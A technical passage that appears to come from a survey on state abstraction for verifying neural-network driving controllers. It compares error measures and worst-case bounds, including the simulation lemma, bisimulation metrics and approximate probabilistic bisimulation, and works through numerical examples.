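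Averaging the distortion causes a further problem for safety. Consider the ten-state cell on its own, with a harmless state as its representative and the difference in crash probability as the distortion. Leaving the blind spot in the cell gives an average distortion of $w/2$, where $w$ is again its share of the visits. Giving it a separate cell removes that distortion but uses an extra $-w\log_2 w-(1-w)\log_2(1-w)$ bits. At a share of 10 per cent, removing a distortion of 0.05 takes 0.47 bits, so the separate cell is worthwhile only if $\beta$ exceeds about 9.4. The threshold rises to about 16 at 1 per cent and about 23 at 0.1 per cent, so the method needs a larger $\beta$ to separate a rarer danger from its harmless neighbours. Weighting states by danger as well as by frequency would correct this, but an engineer would first have to know which states are dangerous. In the experiments every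 state-action pair had equal weight, which avoids neglecting rarely visited states but still gives a single blind spot little influence in a large problem.

### Ranking and refining models

Compression ratio and MAE are most useful for comparing abstract models of the same system. If two models use the same recorded states, predict the same quantity and apply the same weights, the choices that make the figures hard to interpret affect both models in the same way. The comparison of the spatio-temporal and multi-step metrics meets these conditions, and it gave the same result in all twelve cases. MAE is more relevant to safety when the predicted quantity is the failure probability itself, because errors in predicted speed or comfort then don't affect the choice of model.

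An average is also appropriate when the abstract model is used to help with training. Nie and colleagues trained controllers by making each action half the neural network's output and half the abstract model's. In all three tasks, the controllers reached higher rewards sooner than without this guidance. An occasional bad output from the abstract model does limited harm in a simulator, because the network supplies the other half of the action and learning continues.

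In refinement, the errors of individual cells are more useful than their average. An engineer can compute the inner mean of the MAE formula for each cell, multiply it by the cell's share of visits and split the cells with the highest results. In the ten-state example, this identifies the right cell, but the engineer must look at the states inside it to find the right cut. The largest error in each cell is a better guide to where to cut, since it points to the blind spot even when visits there are rare. Refinement can use only the states in the data, so a blind spot that no run has reached will go undetected.

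Rosas proposes that a learning algorithm start with a coarse model and move to a finer one as soon as the error from incomplete learning has fallen to about the size of the error from the abstraction. Refining earlier would bring little benefit, and further learning on the coarse model after that point is mostly wasted. The theory behind this rule uses a worst-case abstraction error, but the experiments used the average, which is much easier to compute. The same reasoning suits a model built from recorded runs. It is better to collect more runs while the uncertainty from small samples exceeds the differences between states in a cell, and to use finer cells once those differences are larger.

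Refinement also takes computing time. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the best current algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. A low compression ratio may therefore have taken many hours of computation to reach, and neither measure includes that time. The paper also describes adapting the requirement to the size of the gap. If an engineer knew that the abstract failure probability was at most 0.002 below the true one, proving a limit of 0.008 on the abstract model would establish a limit of 0.01 for the concrete system. An MAE of 0.002 doesn't justify that step, because the error in the particular probability being checked may be much larger than the average.

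Some later work on extracting models from neural networks proves limits of this kind instead of reporting average errors. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from networks that generate sequences one element at a time, leaves out continuations whose probability is below a threshold, and proves a bound on the resulting error. It compares its approach with MOSAIC, a method that turns a neural controller and its environment into an MDP or an interval model and verifies it with PRISM. The omitted probability is easy to add up for a sequence model because the network supplies the probability of each continuation. A driving controller provides only its own choice of action, so the probabilities of what other traffic does next must come from another source.

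## Worst-case bounds on the error in value functions

Worst-case bounds limit the error at every state, including states that no recorded run has reached. They combine a limit on how much the states in any one cell differ with an argument about how those differences build up as the system moves from cell to cell. Their main weakness is that, at realistic discount factors, many of them are larger than the largest possible value and so are uninformative.

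The ten-state cell is an example of the error such a bound must cover. Suppose the goal earns a reward of 1 at every step, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma=0.95$. The goal is then worth 20 and the crash 0. Each harmless state is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, and the blind spot is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 20 = 9.5. With equal weights, the abstract model gives all ten states the average value, 18.05. This is off by 0.95 at each harmless state and by 8.55 at the blind spot, so the worst-case error is 8.55.

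Almost every bound in this field comes from the same short argument. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in value over all states, and suppose that merging adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in a single step. The error at any state is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the error at the next state, which discounting multiplies by $\gamma$:

$$\Delta\le\varepsilon+\gamma\Delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

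A limit on one step has become a limit on the whole future, at the price of a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Value error and performance loss

Papers on abstraction bound three different quantities that are easy to confuse. Below, $\hat V$ is a value in the abstract model, $V^*$ and $\hat V^*$ are the optimal values in the concrete system and the abstract model, and $\hat\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in the abstract model.

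| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value error for a fixed controller | $\lvert V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(\phi(s))\rvert$ | error in the predicted value of this controller |
| Value error for optimal policies | $\lvert V^*(s)-\hat V^*(\phi(s))\rvert$ | error in the predicted best achievable value |
| Performance loss | $V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi^*}(s)$ | reward lost by running the abstract model's best policy in the real system |

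Verifying a given controller requires a bound on the value error for that controller. This error can be large even when the best achievable value is right and the performance loss is zero. Take two identical states in which braking leads to the goal and accelerating leads to a crash. Merging them is exact, so it introduces neither an error in the best achievable value nor a performance loss. But if the neural network brakes in one state and accelerates in the other, its true values under the rewards above are 19 and 0, while an abstract model with equal weights gives 9.5 for both. The error arises because the merging ignores the network's action, which is the only difference between the two states.

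The remedy is to fix the controller before merging states. Any difference in the network's behaviour between states then appears as a difference in their rewards $R^\pi(s)$ or their transition probabilities $P_\pi(s,s')$.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that performance loss is at most twice the largest error in the value of any fixed policy. In the worst case, the abstract model undervalues the best policy by the full error and overvalues the policy it ranks highest by the same amount. A small performance loss does not imply a small value error, because a model that is off by the same amount for every policy still ranks the best policy first. Much of the literature concerns learning and planning, where performance loss is what matters, so a verifier has to check which quantity a theorem bounds.

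### Merging states with similar optimal action values

The best-known bounds come from Abel and colleagues, who study the abstract model's best policy. Their main result uses the *optimal action value* $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An $\varepsilon$-approximate abstraction of this kind merges two states only if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the performance loss then satisfies

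$$V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi^*}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof first compares action values in the two models, using a process that follows the abstract model for $T$ steps and the concrete system after that. With $T=0$ there is no error. Each additional abstract step discounts the existing error by $\gamma$ and replaces a state's action value with the average over its cell, which adds at most $\varepsilon$. By induction, the error after $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, so action values in the fully abstract model are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones.

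The abstract model may overestimate the value of its highest-valued action by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and underestimate the value of the optimal action by as much, so choosing the abstract model's highest-valued action once loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A second induction covers a policy that chooses actions this way for $t$ steps and acts optimally afterwards. Each step adds at most one more discounted loss of this size, and the sum of these bounds tends to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ as $t$ grows.

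With $\gamma=0.95$, the bounds are $20\varepsilon$ for the error in action values, $40\varepsilon$ for the loss from one choice of action and $800\varepsilon$ for the performance loss. No value can exceed 20, so the bound on performance loss is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025. At that tolerance, the abstract model's optimal values are still accurate to within 0.5. The bound on performance loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicts the best achievable value.

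In experiments, the loss was far smaller than the bound allows. In a taxi problem with 626 states, Abel and colleagues found that tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 made the model smaller without reducing the value of the resulting policy, although the bound permits a loss of 16 to 20. Larger tolerances reduced the value steeply. They explain that the taxi cannot earn any reward once merging removes information needed to reach the goal. In a random problem with 100 states, where many policies are nearly optimal, the value declined smoothly.

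The experimenters built these models by first solving the concrete problem and then merging states whose computed action values were close. This is fine for studying abstraction but defeats its purpose in verification, because an abstract model of a controller's values is no use to someone who already has the exact values.

States with similar action values may also behave differently. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, take a grid in which a robot looks for a target, swap the effects of "up" and "down" in one position, and adjust the rewards there so that the action values stay the same. Merging that position with its mirror image still allows near-optimal behaviour, although the same action now moves the robot in opposite directions from the two positions. They present this as an advantage because it permits much coarser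 models, but it is a hazard for model checking, since the merged cell may give the right value for the reward in question and the wrong probability of reaching a particular place.

### Merging states with similar rewards and transitions

A criterion based on rewards and transitions avoids both difficulties, since it does not require solving the problem and it compares what the states actually do. Abel and colleagues' version is the approximate merging described earlier, with one tolerance $\varepsilon$ for both the rewards and the probabilities of moving into any given cell. The limit on the performance loss is

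$$\frac{2\varepsilon+2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The bound depends on the number of concrete states $|S|$ because the proof allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability of reaching each of up to $|S|$ cells, and weights each error by the largest possible value. For the 11,858 recorded states of the cruise-control task and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is about $1.8\times10^8\,\varepsilon$, which is below 20 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1.1\times10^{-7}$. Estimating a probability to that precision by counting would take on the order of $10^{14}$ visits to each state, so the bound is useless for a model built from recorded runs.

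The published proof also contains a mistake, but the final bound still holds because the simulation lemma proves a smaller one. An intermediate step limits the difference between the action values of merged states to $\varepsilon(1+\gamma(|S|-1))/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is wrong because two merged states may lead to different members of the next cell. For example, suppose two merged states each earn 1 per step. One stays where it is forever, while the other stays with probability 0.99 and otherwise falls into a third state, which earns nothing. Here $\varepsilon=0.01$, and for $\gamma=0.95$ the intermediate limit is 0.58, but the values are 20 and 16.8, a difference of 3.2.

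### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* converts one-step errors in rewards and transitions into an error in value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to analyse how much a learner must explore. It compares the same policy in two models, which makes it the natural tool for checking a fixed controller. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error in reward at any state, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest total error in transition probabilities:

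$$\varepsilon_T=\max_s\sum_D\Big|\sum_{s'\in D}P_\pi(s,s')-\hat P_\pi(\phi(s),D)\Big|$$

This is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(\phi(s))\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The original lemma compares two models with the same states, but the same algebra works between states and cells. The one-step error now combines the reward error, $\varepsilon_R$, with the error from probability that the abstract model assigns to the wrong cell. The model misplaces at most $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability, and each misplaced unit can change the future value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting $\varepsilon_R+\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$ for $\varepsilon$ in the short argument at the start of the section gives the lemma. *A Survey on Model-based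 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that transition errors are much more serious than reward errors, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ applies twice to transition errors.

The lemma gives a much tighter bound than the one with 11,858 states. If merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in their probability of reaching each cell, the total error $\varepsilon_T$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of cells, regardless of the number of concrete states. For a cruise-control model with 1,200 cells, the limit on the value error is about $228{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is informative for $\varepsilon$ below about $9\times10^{-5}$. This tolerance is still demanding, but it assumes that all 1,200 probabilities are wrong by the full amount. Real transitions usually lead to only a few cells, so measuring $\varepsilon_T$ directly can give a tighter bound.

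Lobel and Parr found that the lemma itself wastes a great deal. Its proof allows the model to misplace a further $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability at every step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the part of the probability on which the two models still agree. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of that part survives each step, so after $t$ steps the models agree on at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

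$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(\phi(s))\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

The table compares the two limits when the rewards are exact.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | $\varepsilon_T$ | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 38 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 9,990 | 909 |

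For small errors and moderate discounting, the two bounds are close. As the discount factor approaches 1, the original lemma becomes vacuous, while the newer bound stays below the largest possible value but can come close to it. With $\gamma=0.999$, misplacing 1% of the probability at each step can reduce the value by 90%.

No tighter bound in terms of $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ exists, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches theirs exactly. The real system has two absorbing states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The model differs only in the first state, which earns $\varepsilon_R$ less and moves to the second with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ per step. This transition acts like extra discounting. For performance loss, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) similarly bounds the value that an agent can lose in one episode by treating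 each cell as a single state, and proves that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

Such results show that the bound is tight for the worst system with a given error, which may be very unlike the system being verified. In the ten-state cell, the total variation distance at the blind spot was 0.45, so $\varepsilon_T=0.9$. Lobel and Parr's bound is 17.9, about twice the actual error of 8.55, and the original lemma gives 171. Lobel and Parr's bound is loose here because it allows the same error to recur at every step, whereas this system passes through the cell once. A tighter bound requires more information than the size of the largest error, such as which states receive the misplaced probability.

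### Bisimulation metrics

A *bisimulation metric* measures how differently two states behave, and it takes into account how much the differences in their next states matter. Exact bisimulation is too strict for this purpose. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, it separates two states whose transitions agree completely if their rewards differ by any amount, however small. The metric replaces this yes-or-no answer with a distance:

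$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big\{|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big\}$$

$W_d$ is again the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. It pairs up the possible next states of $s$ and $t$ as closely as possible, as measured by $d$, so $d$ appears on both sides of the equation. A function that satisfies such an equation is a *fixed point*.

One can find this distance by iteration. The iteration starts with a distance of 0 between all states, and each round puts the current distances into the right-hand side to get the next ones. The first round compares immediate rewards, the second also compares rewards one step later, and so on. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the process converges to a single answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, 149 rounds bring every distance to within 0.01 of its final value.

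The metric is useful because the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them, $|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t)$. The proof is again by induction over steps. If the claim holds for the next states, pairing them in the best way shows that their expected values differ by at most $W_d$. Adding the difference in rewards gives the claim for $s$ and $t$.

This inequality covers only optimal values. Bounding the values of a given controller requires fixing its policy and defining the distance on the resulting Markov chain, which removes the maximum over actions. The distance then bounds differences in $V^\pi$. If no two states in a cell are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, merging them adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so the abstract model's values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, regardless of the number of states. In the ten-state example,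 the goal and the crash are 20 apart. A harmless state and the blind spot differ in where half of their transition probability goes, so their distance is 0.95 × 0.5 × 20 = 9.5, which equals the difference between their values.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the metric requires. Each round solves a linear program for every pair of states and every action, and with $|S|$ states each program can have $|S|^2$ variables. For 11,858 states, that means about 70 million pairs and up to 141 million variables per program. Norman Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced the metric for finite systems in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first published in 2004). They give a total running time of order $|A||S|^4\log|S|$ times the number of rounds. A follow-up, *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), puts the worst case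 for a single program at $|S|^3\log|S|$, which would make the total larger. Programs are much smaller when each state has few successors, as is common in recorded data.

The same follow-up compares these computations with the linear program that finds the optimal value function directly, which has only $|S|$ variables. For a fixed controller, the exact values come from a single system of $|S|$ linear equations. So anyone with enough compute to calculate the metric on the concrete states can also calculate the values it is supposed to bound.

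Faster algorithms narrow the difference. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, shows that the metric equals the value of a *robust* MDP, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Each state of this robust MDP is a pair of original states. The player chooses actions to maximize the difference between the two states, and the opponent pairs up their next states to minimize it. Algorithms for robust MDPs can therefore compute the metric. In Pérez's experiments, one of them, robust policy iteration, was more efficient than applying the equation repeatedly. For a fixed discount factor, the number of operations it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

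Verification can also do without the exact metric. Ferns and colleagues define it as the smallest distance that one round of the equation does not increase. An engineer can propose a simple distance, such as a multiple of the physical distance between two cars, and check that one round never makes it larger. If so, it is at least as large as the true metric everywhere, so it also bounds differences in value. This matters for continuous quantities such as speed and position. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves that a unique metric exists there too, but there are infinitely many pairs of states, so they can't all be listed.

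### Comparing behaviour at the borders of cells

The bounds so far compare states one step at a time, but a car may spend many steps in the same cell. The abstract model must capture where the car leaves the cell and how much reward it collects inside it. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) bases its conditions on this idea, comparing an action in the abstract model with an *option*, a partial policy that runs in the concrete system until it leaves the current cell. The abstract action is $(\alpha,\beta)$-realizable if some option does almost as well from every state at which the system can enter the cell. The abstract model may overstate the reward collected inside the cell by at most $\alpha$, and the discounted frequency of moving to any other cell by at most $\beta$, with both quantities multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1.

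If every abstract action is realizable, the abstract model overstates the value of the combined options by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\beta\,|\hat S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\hat\gamma)},$$

where $|\hat S|$ is the number of cells and $\hat\gamma$ is the abstract model's own discount factor. The number of concrete states has disappeared, and it may even be infinite. The result is still demanding for a fine division. With 1,200 cells, $\alpha=0$ and both discount factors at 0.95, it is empty unless $\beta$ is below about $2\times10^{-6}$. With ten cells the threshold is $2.5\times10^{-4}$, so the approach suits a few large cells better than thousands of small ones. Large cells also permit a smaller $\hat\gamma$, which reduces the bound further, but only if the system always takes many steps to leave a cell and rewards are sparse.

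The conditions fail when a cell's entrances are too different. Cipollone and colleagues give the example of a room that a robot can cross in 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted chances of reaching the exit are 0.57 and 0.34. An abstract model with a value of 0.6 is within a tolerance of 0.09 for the near entrance but not for the far one. Letting abstract transitions depend on the previous cell as well as the current one partly solves this, because the previous cell often shows which entrance the system used. This captures some of the dependence on history that ordinary merging ignores, but it makes the abstract model larger.

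The theorem is meant for building a controller out of options, but it can also help to check an existing one. The network's own behaviour inside each cell is an option, and if it meets the two conditions from every entrance, the bound applies to the network. The bound limits only how far the abstract model can overstate the value. If the value measures safety, overstatement is the error that matters, and the bound ensures that the real controller cannot be much worse than the abstract model predicts. A very pessimistic abstract model would satisfy the conditions trivially, so Cipollone and colleagues also require optimism, meaning that the abstract model never undervalues any option, before they conclude that its best policy is nearly optimal in the real system.

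### Preserving averages instead of individual values

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, relax the requirement that merged states behave alike. Let $N$ be the matrix whose rows hold the weights of the concrete states in each abstract state. The abstract chain is *homomorphic* to the concrete one if

$$\hat P N=NP_\pi\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat R=NR^\pi.$$

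The value of each abstract state is exactly the weighted average of the concrete values, $\hat V=NV^\pi$, if moving in the abstract model and then spreading the probability over concrete states gives the same result as spreading it first and then moving in the concrete system. Zhao and colleagues prove that an abstract chain that meets this condition exists for every policy if and only if every transition distribution of the concrete system is a combination of the rows of $N$. For example, if all transition distributions are mixtures of the same two distributions, two abstract states are enough, however many different mixtures occur.

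A "value-preserving" abstraction here preserves only the average value of a cell under the assumed weights. The ten-state cell with equal weights satisfies the condition, because every transition leads to the goal, the crash or a mixture of the two, and the goal and the crash each have their own cell. Its abstract value of 18.05 is the exact average of nine values of 19 and one of 9.5. The error at the blind spot is still 8.55, because the guarantee applies to a car that starts in a random member of the cell, drawn with the assumed weights, and not to one that starts in the blind spot.

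For cases where the condition fails, the paper gives a bound on the error in a policy's performance, averaged over the starting states. However, one step of the printed proof still assumes the condition, and a small example contradicts the result. Suppose a system starts in state $a$ and moves to $d$, which shares a cell with $c$. State $c$ leads to $x$ and $d$ leads to $y$, and $x$ and $y$ share another cell. State $x$ earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the run then ends. With equal weights and $\gamma=0.95$, the abstract model predicts a value of 0.95² × 0.5 = 0.45, but the real value is 0. The paper's formula gives an error bound of zero. Putting the true concrete values into the formula would repair the proof, but those values are unknown. The exact result is sound, but the approximate one should not be used to support a safety claim in its present form.

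### Counting only the states that matter to a policy

Weighting errors by visits also removes the dependence on the number of states. Besides their earlier result on the value of one policy, Mustakim and Lehnert bound the performance loss. This bound requires the errors to be small both when weighted by the visits of the truly best policy and when weighted by those of the abstract model's best policy. With exact rewards and $\gamma=0.95$, the loss is at most $380\,\varepsilon_p$ if the weighted transition error is at most $\varepsilon_p$ in both cases, so the bound is informative up to an error of about 0.05. Compared with the bound of Abel and colleagues for similar rewards and transitions, it has no factor for the number of states and one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

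The paper's example of a long chain of positions with a reward at one end shows the drawback of weighting the error. The abstract model has one cell for the rewarded end and one for all other positions. Only the position next to the end can reach it in one step, and the merged model is badly wrong there. The largest transition error is above 1 for almost every chain length, but the weighted error is small because a run passes through that position once and spends the rest of its time elsewhere. If the end of the chain were a crash instead of a reward, the bound would allow a large error in the one state from which a crash is imminent.

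The choice of policy matters just as much. For a policy that always moves away from the reward, merging the whole chain into a single cell introduces no error, since the reward never occurs. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning describes a version of the simulation lemma for cases where one policy collected the data and another is being evaluated. The bound includes the model's average error on the data and a second term for the difference between the two policies. For the controllers in the driving study without their added incentive to explore, such a bound would have to include the second term even if the abstract model fitted the recorded runs perfectly.

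## How the error grows with time when the question is the probability of failure

A model can predict discounted values almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether the car will crash. With $\gamma=0.95$, an event at step 100 has weight $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Suppose a crash has a penalty of 1 and nothing else is penalized. If the concrete system always crashes at step 100 and the abstract model never does, their values differ by only 0.006, although their failure probabilities differ by 1. A discount factor closer to 1 gives late crashes more weight, but it also loosens the worst-case bounds on value.

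*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method that overrides a learning controller's unsafe actions, measures safety without discounting, so a violation counts the same whenever it happens. Without discounting, something else has to stop the errors from adding up, and the simplest choice is a time limit.

### A bound for a fixed number of steps

Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all concrete states, between the true distribution over cells after one step and the abstract model's distribution. This is half of the $\varepsilon_T$ in the simulation lemma. As before, crash states have their own cells.

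The bound follows from the argument that Lobel and Parr used for values, in which the two models still agree on at least $1-\delta$ of the remaining probability after each step. If we run the two systems side by side and pair their next cells as closely as possible, they pass through the same cells for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$, and in that case either both have crashed or neither has. With $p_H$ and $\hat p_H$ for the true and abstract probabilities of a crash within $H$ steps,

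$$\big|p_H(s)-\hat p_H(\phi(s))\big|\le 1-(1-\delta)^H\le H\delta.$$

| One-step error $\delta$ | 51 steps | 1,000 steps | 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 97% |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 30% |

Two of Nie and colleagues' driving tasks were limited to 51 steps, whereas an hour of driving at ten steps per second takes 36,000. To keep the error over that hour below one in a thousand, $\delta$ must be below about $3\times10^{-8}$. Estimating a probability that precisely by counting would take on the order of $10^{15}$ visits.

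Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for finite and continuous state spaces. It covers every property that depends only on the labels seen in the first $H$ steps, such as crashing or "brakes within five steps of a warning". They also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can tell the two systems apart. Suppose someone picks one of the systems with a fair coin and shows the observer a run from it, and the observer guesses which system was picked. If the distributions of runs are at distance $f$, the best possible guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12f$. For $\delta=0.001$, this probability is at most 52.5 per cent after 51 steps and 82 per cent after 1,000.

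No smaller bound in terms of $\delta$ and $H$ is valid for all systems. In Bian and Abate's example, one state loops forever and another moves to a target state with probability $\delta$ at each step. Their probabilities of reaching the target within $H$ steps differ by exactly $1-(1-\delta)^H$, which equals the bound. But for a particular system the bound can be far too large. In the ten-state cell with equal weights, $\delta$ is 0.45. The true error at the blind spot is 0.45 at every horizon, since the system leaves the cell after one step, while the bound is 0.45 after one step, 0.70 after two and 0.997 after ten.

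### No bound without a time limit

If the target in Bian and Abate's example is a crash, the looping state never crashes. A state that leaks with probability one in a million at each step has about a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing within 1,000 steps, but it crashes eventually with probability 1. However small $\delta$ is, the two probabilities of ever crashing can differ by 1. A model built from recorded runs contains this error if the leak never occurred in the data. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, give a similar example in which three states are alike to within any chosen tolerance above zero, but their probabilities of eventually reaching the goal are 0, ½ and 1.

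Measures of similarity between states have the same weakness. The *bisimilarity distance*, an undiscounted relative of the bisimulation metric, bounds the difference between two states' probabilities of ever crashing. It is 1 for states with different labels, and otherwise the expected distance between next states under the pairing that minimizes it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Markov chain in which two pairs of states both have a distance of 0.05. When the transition probabilities change slightly, one distance grows in proportion to the change and the other jumps to 1, a difference that can't be predicted from the original value of 0.05.

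Even exact merging is unsafe if the probabilities are estimates, because the distance between two states may jump from 0 in the same way. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter equivalence that rules this out. Two states are equivalent only if their runs can be paired so that, with probability 1, they eventually meet in the same state. The runs can then continue as one, and small errors can no longer separate them. Two separate looping states fail this test because their runs never meet.

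The 2026 paper proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for equivalent states, extends the analysis to non-equivalent states, and adds a polynomial-time test to PRISM. In a model of a data-transfer protocol, the share of pairs whose distance changes continuously fell from 35 per cent with 89 states to 23 per cent with 143. The share was 95 per cent in a model of oscillators, and every pair passed in several other benchmarks. The largest model in which any pair failed had 173 states, because computing the distance takes a lot of memory. The clustered cruise-control models had at least 1,200 cells, so this test is not yet practical for them.

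### Approximate probabilistic bisimulation

The side-by-side argument also works when the two systems move to cells that are merely similar. *Approximate probabilistic bisimulation* makes this precise. It is a symmetric relation $R$ between states that have the same labels and satisfy, for every set of states $A$,

$$P(s,A)\le P(t,R(A))+\delta,$$

where $R(A)$ contains every state related to a member of $A$. Whatever $s$ does, $t$ can do something similar, except for at most $\delta$ of the probability. A tolerance of zero gives exact bisimulation.

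Bian and Abate show how to get such a relation by dividing the state space into cells. If any two states in a cell have the same label and their distributions over the next cell differ by at most $\delta$, the abstract model can copy the transitions of one representative state per cell. Every concrete state is then approximately bisimilar to its cell. The model can also use a weighted average of the distributions of a cell's states, because an average of distributions that are all within $\delta$ of a given one is also within $\delta$ of it.

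One test of this bound uses a small weather model whose state consists of today's rain (yes or no) and a humidity between 0 and 1. With 1,000 humidity intervals, the tolerance is 0.001, so probabilities over three days are accurate to within 0.003. The abstract model gives a 0.365437 chance of two consecutive rainy days. The exact chance is 0.365845, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound.

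How much the relation preserves depends on the property. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can also describe the risk at states along the way, as in "the car never enters a state from which a crash within ten steps has a probability above 0.01". Spork and colleagues collect the known results:

| Property | Accuracy for states related with tolerance $\delta$ |
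|---|---|
| LTL with a time limit of $H$ steps | probabilities differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^H$ |
| Reaching a target at any time | no useful limit in general |
| The same, with labels on all states that cannot reach the target | probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ times the expected length of the run |
| PCTL formulas whose thresholds leave a margin of $\delta$ | both states satisfy the formula, or neither does |

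The relation does not carry over along a chain of states. If each state resembles the next to within 0.01, two states a hundred steps apart may have nothing in common. An engineer who builds cells by repeatedly adding the nearest neighbour could put both in one cell. Some papers use a weaker definition that compares only sets closed under the relation, meaning sets that contain everything related to their members. Bian and Abate construct two states that satisfy this definition for an arbitrarily small tolerance, although one reaches the target within two steps with certainty and the other never does. This weakness disappears if every pair of states in a cell meets the tolerance, as their construction requires.

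The known algorithm for finding the best relation takes on the order of $n^7$ operations for $n$ states, or about $4\times10^{21}$ for 1,200 states. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding the version suited to merging, in which related states form separate groups, is NP-complete. Checking a given division of the states into cells is much easier because it only requires comparing the states within each cell. If the question has a short time limit, a looser relation may be enough. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) defines one that compares only the first $k$ steps, and gives examples in which the tolerance needed grows with $k$.

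### Grids over continuous states

For continuous states such as position and speed, the usual method assumes that the probability density of the next state changes smoothly with the present state. If two states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, their next-state densities differ by at most $K\Delta$ at any point, where $K$ is the *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the density can change. Adding up this difference over a state space of volume $V$ gives at most $KV\Delta$, and the total variation distance is half of that. To keep this distance within $\delta$, Bian and Abate require cells with a diameter of at most $2\delta/(KV)$.

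Alessandro Abate, Joost-Pieter Katoen, John Lygeros and Maria Prandini published the analysis behind many such formulas in 2010. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, build on it to show that a controller with a safety probability of $\alpha$ on a regular grid has a safety probability of at least about

$$\alpha-H\,K\,V\,\Delta$$

in the continuous system. The error is linear in the number of steps and in the cell diameter. To guarantee a safety probability of 0.99, an engineer can demand $0.99+HKV\Delta$ on the grid, but this is only possible if the error is below 0.01.

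The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a state space with sides of length 1, a very smooth density with $K=1$, and an allowed total error of 0.01 over 51 steps, Bian and Abate's condition needs about 2,600 cells in one dimension, 13 million in two, 86 billion in three and $7\times10^{14}$ in four. In 2013, Sadegh Soudjani and Abate reduced the number of cells by using small ones only where the density changes quickly.

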